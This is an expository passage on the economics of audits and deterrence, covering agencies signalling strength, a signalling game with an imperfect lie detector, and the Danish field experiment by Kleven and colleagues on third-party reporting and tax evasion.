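Suppose taxpayers in the last example believe that the agency can find hidden income with probability 0.8, and that otherwise its audits find nothing. To deter them, the agency must audit 0.5/0.8, or about 63 percent, of low returns. If they put the probability below 0.5, even auditing every return wouldn't be enough.

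The authority can also signal, because it now knows something that individuals don't. Kotowski and colleagues describe how strong agencies may spend money to show what they can do, and how weak ones may imitate them. The American tax agency publicises fraud cases just before the April filing deadline, while police sometimes leave suspects uncertain. Lawmakers may want weak agencies to pass for strong ones, since a bluff can deter people whom the agency couldn't catch. But if weak agencies are common, the imitation makes people doubt the strong ones.

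### An alarm instead of an audit

Some checks provide only imperfect evidence of whether a report is true. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, add a detector to a cheap-talk game. The detector is more likely to sound an alarm when a report is false than when it is true. If the alarm were equally likely in both cases, it would provide no information and the game would be ordinary cheap talk. A detector that never made a mistake would expose every false report.

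In their game the two sides have opposite interests, because the individual always wants the authority to guess her type wrongly. No separating equilibrium exists, because if reports revealed every type, each type would gain by imitating the other.

In the claims office, if lying carries no penalty, a detector that is right nine times in ten can't make people honest either. If everybody were honest, every alarm would be false, and an office free to choose its response would ignore it. People who weren't entitled would then gain by lying. So everybody ticks "entitled", and the alarm only serves the same purpose as the hidden record described earlier.

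In Pawlick and colleagues' game, good detectors remove some of the equilibria in which both types send the same report. A detector encourages honesty more by catching most lies than by rarely accusing honest people. Individuals who deceive sometimes benefit from an accurate detector, perhaps because the authority then trusts reports that pass.

### Checking the checks in Denmark

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested how people respond to checks, using a field experiment with the Danish tax authority. They randomly chose half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers for a thorough audit and left the other half unaudited. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

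In Denmark, employers report wages to the tax authority, and banks report the interest they pay. Only the taxpayer reports other income, such as much of what self-employed people earn. Kleven and colleagues found that evasion was close to zero for income that a third party also reported and substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income.

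That mostly answers the title's question with "unable". If honesty came mainly from conscience, people should have been about as honest about one kind of income as the other. The comparison isn't perfect, since people who are willing to cheat may choose work that makes it easy. Graetz and colleagues had also noted that American auditors miss some of the cash people conceal. If Danish auditors did too, even in thorough audits, the true gap in honesty between the two kinds of income is wider than the measured one.

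The audits and letters both raised the income that people reported themselves, but neither changed the income that third parties reported, where there was hardly any evasion to deter. People who have been through an audit may expect another, or may have learned how much an auditor can find.

Kleven and colleagues also found that higher marginal tax rates led to slightly more evasion of self-reported income, whereas Graetz and colleagues' model predicts less. In the model, evasion falls because the agency audits more when there is more to recover. The Danish estimate compares how many taxpayers cluster at the incomes where the tax rate jumps, using the incomes they reported and the incomes auditors found. Audit rates need not rise at those incomes, so the estimate isn't a clean test of the model.

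A third party's report is useful only if the third party doesn't share the individual's reasons for lying. An employer who deducts wages as a cost has little to gain by understating them. But a doctor who certifies that a patient can't work may want to keep the patient. If the authority can't check the certificate either, it faces the same signalling game with the doctor as the sender.
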